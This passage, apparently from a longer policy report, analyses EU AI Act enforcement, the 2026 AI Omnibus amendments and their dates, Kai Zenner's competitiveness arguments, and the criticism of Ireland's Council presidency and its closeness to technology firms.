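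Axel Voss made a similar complaint in the autumn, although he had warned against too much regulation throughout the negotiations. He told a Politico podcast that enforcement was "not on the level" he would like and that the Commission's working methods did not suit such a fast-moving technology. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) summarises his remarks along with a New York Times investigation that partly excuses the AI Office. The Act generally exempts testing before a model's release, so it was unclear how the law applied to the break-in, a problem that more staff would not have solved.

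In the Commission's first, mild reply, its official told Soares that the AI Office intended to continue a "constructive dialogue" with developers while watching the market and the concerns of national regulators and citizens. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, later said that the EU would keep enforcing its rules. The Commission has also pointed out that enforcement depends on member states giving national authorities enough resources. The complaint of silence in July was a little unfair because, although the Commission could have spoken up, it could not yet compel OpenAI to answer anything.

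By late November the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details of their recent safety incidents, including how many there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. Pour Demain, other groups and two MEPs urged EU leaders to let the AI Office go further if necessary, with evaluations, fines and removal from the market. They also pointed out that the Act's most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves, and asked for the means to check those claims. This objection is more serious than the one about speed, since even a prompt request gets only the information a company chooses to give.

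The AI Office has political reasons for caution too. When the Commission announced an €890 million fine on Google under another digital law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened it with serious consequences. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, which campaigned for firm enforcement, wanted the office to concentrate on the few developers with the most capable models. Touzet told Soares that the office's first three to six months would probably set the tone for years. The six months end on 2 February 2027.

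## Competitiveness: Kai Zenner's address and the 2026 Brussels panel

In 2024, the year the AI Act became law, Kai Zenner spoke at the IIEA about how Europe could compete in AI. The institute planned a panel in Brussels on the same question for 30 September 2026. Between the two events, the EU amended the Act through the AI Omnibus, which dealt with some of the problems Zenner had pointed out.

### Zenner's address

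According to the IIEA's undated abstract, Zenner outlined the Act's risk-based approach and its effects along the "AI value chain", which runs from a model's developer to the people who use the finished product. He also discussed the Act's good and bad features, and the opportunities and risks for Europe's competitiveness.

His reasoning is recorded in other sources, though he may have argued differently in Dublin. The European Court of Auditors hosts the slides from his talk on nearly the same subject, and two law firms published accounts of his views around that time.

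In the slides, Zenner estimates that the Act bans less than 1 per cent of AI systems and treats 5 to 15 per cent as high-risk. He illustrates the value chain with a job application to Hamburg's city hall. OpenAI has to test its model for systemic risks. Oracle, which supplies components, has to document its product and help its customers comply. SAP, the German software company that turns these parts into a recruitment tool, has to meet the high-risk requirements. The city hall has duties as the user of the tool, and the job seeker can complain to a regulator and ask for an explanation of the decision.

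The Commission's first draft put most of these duties on the companies at the end of the chain. Zenner thought this would have left the developers of general-purpose models, often large American companies, unregulated, while their European customers would have faced heavy fines and lacked the information they needed to comply. If he is right, the duties that Parliament and the Council added for model developers help European firms to compete.

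He also approved of the Act's use of the OECD's definition of AI, its sandboxes and its reliance on technical standards. In the talk that Simmons & Simmons summarised in August 2024, he said the Act was "no regulatory monster". He thought a trustworthy framework that other countries copied would give the EU a huge advantage, but said Europe was far from having one and that "the AI gap is widening".

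### Zenner's objections

The Act borrows its method from EU product-safety law, under which a manufacturer shows that a toy or a medical device meets the rules before selling it. Zenner doubted that this method suits AI. Unlike most toys, an AI system can change after it is sold, through updates and new uses, so its maker may have to assess it repeatedly. The Act also protects fundamental rights, and the bodies that write technical standards for products had little experience with these.

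His second worry was overlap between laws. He counted 116 EU laws for the digital sector in November 2023, of which 77 were in force, 29 under discussion and 10 planned. The total is a poor measure of the burden on any one company, since few companies are subject to all of these laws. His examples of actual conflict are better evidence. Researchers and lawyers had warned his office since 2021 that the AI Act would interfere with the GDPR, the rules for online platforms and the EU's machinery law, which had its own definitions and criteria for AI.

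Zenner expected the national regulators to interpret the Act differently, too. He told Sickinghe in *AI Act in progress* that the negotiators had failed to agree on a one-stop shop for companies, and that a lack of money and experts could even make the Act fail. Companies would see all their obligations only during 2027, once the guidelines and codes that complete the law were ready.

He said the vague wording made full compliance "mission-impossible" for a company that wanted to achieve it. Some companies were paying for outside assessments that the Act did not require. His slides list accounting and law firms as the big winners, and law firms published both accounts of his views.

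By 2025 Zenner was franker about the motives behind the Act. In GZERO Media's *Europe's AI Act*, an interview from a conference in Geneva, he said, "We wanted to be first with a flashy AI law." By then, some of Europe's largest companies were complaining that the Act was being introduced too fast and too rigidly. Zenner replied that its makers had designed it to evolve.

### Why the Commission reopened the Act

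The Commission proposed the first big change to the AI Act on 19 November 2025. The proposal was an omnibus, a law that amends several others at once, and formed part of a wider package on digital rules. The first high-risk requirements were due to apply less than nine months later, but the technical standards were late, and many member states were late in naming regulators and the bodies that certify products.

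Zenner had listed the standards among the Act's strengths, because a company that follows one can presume that it complies. But the Act relied on them so heavily that the high-risk rules could hardly start without them.

The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) estimates savings of €297 million to €433 million for businesses, public authorities and citizens, which is less than a euro per person in the EU. The Commission did not carry out an impact assessment because, it said, the changes were technical and left no policy options to compare. This was a weak excuse, since Parliament and the Council found several other options within months and wrote them into the law.

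Parliament and the Council adopted the Omnibus quickly. Parliament adopted its position on 26 March 2026 by 569 votes to 45, with 23 abstentions, according to Fudan University's *The EU AI Act's First Revision* (2026). The European Commission welcomed the political agreement on 7 May in *EU agrees to simplify AI rules to boost innovation* (2026). Parliament approved the final text by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, so the compromise had less support than Parliament's own version. The Council of the EU's *Timeline* dates the last approval to 29 June. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, the Omnibus entered into force on 27 July, six days before the original deadline for high-risk systems.

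### What the AI Omnibus changed

The final text is the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). It differs from the Commission's proposal on most of the main points:

| Subject | The Act as first enacted | Commission's proposal | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk systems in listed uses | From 2 August 2026 | Start tied to the availability of standards or other support | From 2 December 2027 |
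| High-risk AI in regulated products | From 2 August 2027 | Start tied to the availability of standards or other support | From 2 August 2028 |
| Staff's understanding of AI | Companies must ensure it | Governments and the Commission must encourage it | Companies must support it, but need not guarantee any level |
| Systems in a listed area that their maker considers low-risk | Maker must register them | No registration | Maker must register them, with fewer details |
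| AI in machinery | Under the AI Act | Under the AI Act, with new guidance | Under the machinery law, with equivalent requirements to follow by August 2028 |
| AI that makes sexual images of real people without consent, or child abuse material | No specific ban | No specific ban | Banned; companies have until 2 December 2026 to comply |

Companies can plan more easily for fixed dates than for a start that depends on somebody else's work, but if the standards are late again, companies will face the same problem in December 2027.

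The Omnibus also narrows the meaning of "safety component", which decides whether AI inside a product counts as high-risk. Software that stops lift doors from closing on a passenger would count as a safety component, but software that shortens the wait for a lift normally would not, unless its failure could endanger someone. This change could matter more to manufacturers than the delay, because it is permanent.

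Developers of systems already on sale got four more months, until 2 December 2026, to add machine-readable marks to AI-generated content. Other transparency duties began on 2 August 2026 as planned, according to the law firm COBALT. Medium-sized companies that had outgrown the Act's concessions for small ones now receive some of them. But national authorities have until August 2027 to set up their sandboxes, according to the Council's press release, so one of the main forms of help for small firms will arrive late too.

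Some of the uncertainty Zenner complained about remains. By August 2027 the Commission has to decide where other product laws already give equal protection, so that parts of the AI Act need not apply. Until then, a maker of medical devices or toys can't be sure which requirements it will have to meet under which law.

The exemption for systems already on sale also encourages firms to sell early. One unit on the market before the deadline exempts later units of the same design, so a firm with a doubtful product has a reason to release it in 2027.

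### Michael McNamara's position

Two MEPs led Parliament's work on the Omnibus as co-rapporteurs. Michael McNamara, for the civil liberties committee, is a barrister and former member of the Dáil who has represented Ireland South since 2024. He is an independent in Irish politics but sits with the liberal Renew group in Parliament. Arba Kokalari, for the internal market committee, is a Swedish member of the European People's Party.

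McNamara did not oppose simplification. In February 2025 he acknowledged a degree of overregulation in the EU, according to Mathew's *EU's AI policy pivot due to overall sense of overregulation*. He also accepted the main reason for the delay, that companies could not reasonably comply before the standards existed.

In *Ireland's digital moment*, McNamara (2026) objected to the omnibus method, arguing that such laws move fast and that lobbyists can use them to weaken protections without much scrutiny. He complained about the missing impact assessment and wrote that the result of such laws is "not always simpler — sometimes it is just weaker". His co-rapporteur, Kokalari, was more enthusiastic. According to *AI Act*, the European Parliament's press release on the final vote, Kokalari told entrepreneurs and engineers that "we are pressing the pause button on the AI Act", while McNamara stressed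 that the Act's structure had survived.

The exemption for machinery was a concession that McNamara described as limited and safeguarded. He was proudest of the ban on "nudification" tools, which make nude images of real people from ordinary photographs. The ban covers tools built for this purpose and general image generators that lack reasonable safeguards against it. On this point the amended Act is stricter than the original, so it is hard to describe the Omnibus as deregulation alone.

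The IIEA does not appear to have held an event with McNamara on the Omnibus, although he was the Irish politician closest to it.

### Does the Act hold back European AI?

Zenner thought it did, at least in part. He argued that European companies hesitate to develop AI because they cannot plan around unclear rules, so most buy American products instead. The industry association DIGITALEUROPE (2026) warned in February that a delay alone would send a damaging signal to manufacturers and health technology firms, which were then making investment decisions.

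On the other side, Armangau (2025) reported in *European Commission proposes delaying full implementation of AI Act to 2027* that experts and MEPs regretted the retreat from rules the EU had adopted only a year earlier. Every postponement also means that people who apply for a job or a loan wait longer for the Act's protections. Companies that prepared for August 2026 have spent money that their slower competitors have so far saved.

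The strongest argument against the Act is that uncertainty can put off investors before a rule applies. The argument that the Act explains Europe's lag is much weaker. The high-risk requirements have never applied, so nobody has been able to measure their cost in practice. In his own slides, Zenner credits the United States with more venture capital, research spending and talent, and with a unified digital market, and he shows Europe falling behind before the Act existed. Even DIGITALEUROPE attributed the heaviest burdens on European industry to two other laws, on data sharing and cybersecurity.

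EU leaders faced some of these other causes when they met in Dublin on 13 November 2026 for the bloc's first AI summit. Arthur Mensch, head of the French developer Mistral, and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton briefed them. *EU leaders meet in Dublin for the bloc’s first AI summit* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the EU's plan for "gigafactories", very large computing centres for AI, was stalling at the time. Changes to the AI Act will not supply the computing power that these centres were meant to provide.

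### The Brussels panel

The IIEA and Microsoft announced a panel, "Harnessing AI for Growth and Competitiveness: Priorities for the Irish Presidency", for the evening of 30 September 2026, at Microsoft's Brussels office and online. No public account appears to confirm whether it took place or who spoke.

The IIEA's notice lists three panellists: Lucilla Sioli of the AI Office; Zach Meyers, research director of the Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE); and Susanne Rompel, head of European government affairs at SAP. Katarina Wallin Bureau of Microsoft was to welcome the audience. The panel was to discuss how Ireland could use its six-month presidency of the Council, which began in July, to steer EU policy on AI. It would also review progress since the 2024 report on European competitiveness by Mario Draghi, the former president of the European Central Bank.

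The notice is about adoption, innovation and productivity, and does not mention the AI Act, whereas Zenner's address was meant to weigh the Act's merits. The change may be because the fight over the Omnibus had ended by September 2026, but the choice of hosts and guests probably contributed too. SAP builds on other firms' models, so it benefits from the duties on their developers, but it also benefits from the delay for high-risk systems, which spares it some costs of its own.

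Sioli's place on the panel was more sensitive because her office had sent its first formal requests to model developers five weeks earlier, and Microsoft has signed the office's code of practice. Officials often speak at events hosted by companies, and Microsoft's role in this one was disclosed. Still, a regulator who speaks at the office of a company she supervises should be asked about enforcement, and the notice gives no sign that anyone planned to do so.

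### Ireland and the technology companies

The presidency's programme also emphasised competitiveness. Peter Burke, the Minister for Enterprise, Tourism and Employment, centred his department's priorities on a more competitive and innovative economy. The main event was an International AI Summit in Dublin on 14 October, with the theme "Harnessing AI to Revolutionise Europe’s Competitiveness".

*At Ireland’s AI Summit, Tech Industry Dominates as Civil Society Sits Out* (Carolan, 2026) reports that companies and business groups had 37 of the 45 speaking slots. Politicians had seven, and a trade unionist, whom the organisers added after complaints, had one. The government launched a "Dublin Declaration" on trusted, safe and sovereign AI at the summit. *Riverdance Inside, Protestors Outside at Ireland’s Big AI Branding Bash* (Carolan, 2026) reports that several attendees thought the summit was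 mostly an exercise in national branding.

Ireland's role as chair of the Council's negotiations drew more serious criticism. In July more than 50 academics signed an open letter asking Ireland to step aside from digital and tax files, citing its "questionable track record" on both, according to The Irish Times' *Government should not chair EU debates on tech policy, academics say* (2026). Two companies, thought to be Apple and Microsoft, paid almost 40 per cent of Ireland's corporate tax in 2024, about €11 billion, according to The Brussels Times' *Leaked AI proposal, open letter, Google drinks* (2026).

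The critics' best evidence is a draft that the privacy group noyb obtained in September. In it, the Irish presidency appears to propose letting companies train AI on personal data without first asking for consent. Member states had removed a similar clause from the main text in June, and a campaigner at Corporate Europe Observatory said the Irish version went further than the Commission's. The draft belongs to the wider Digital Omnibus, which would amend the GDPR among other laws. The Council had approved the AI Omnibus under Cyprus's presidency, just before Ireland took over.

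A spokesperson for the presidency replied that it was working to reduce burdens on business while fully upholding privacy and fundamental rights, but declined to say whether Ireland was acting as an honest broker. Barry Colfer, the IIEA's director of research, defended Ireland, telling The Brussels Times that Irish governments take that role "really seriously" and that the country's position reflects a normal division of views within the EU. Germany and other large states informally back the idea in the draft, which partly supports his view but does not explain why Ireland, as chair, would go beyond the Commission's proposal if it only wanted a compromise.

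McNamara had taken a middle position in July. He thought Ireland's closeness to the industry gave it useful knowledge, but also an obligation to show that it was not serving "whichever Big Tech executive happened to visit Dublin most recently".

The criticism in The Brussels Times is aimed at the Irish government, and the reception it describes was Google's, not the IIEA's. The institute does not chair negotiations and has no duty to broker a compromise, but its choice of partners still raises a similar question. Besides the Brussels panel with Microsoft, it organised an event with Apple at Apple's new Dublin office, according to an undated IIEA notice, *The Irish Presidency’s Digital Policy Priorities*. Burke was to give the keynote, and the subjects included the EU's drive to simplify its rules. The announced panellists were a technology industry lobbyist, a senior official from Burke's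 department and Barry O'Sullivan, a computer scientist at University College Cork. Neither event's notice lists anyone from a trade union or a privacy group.
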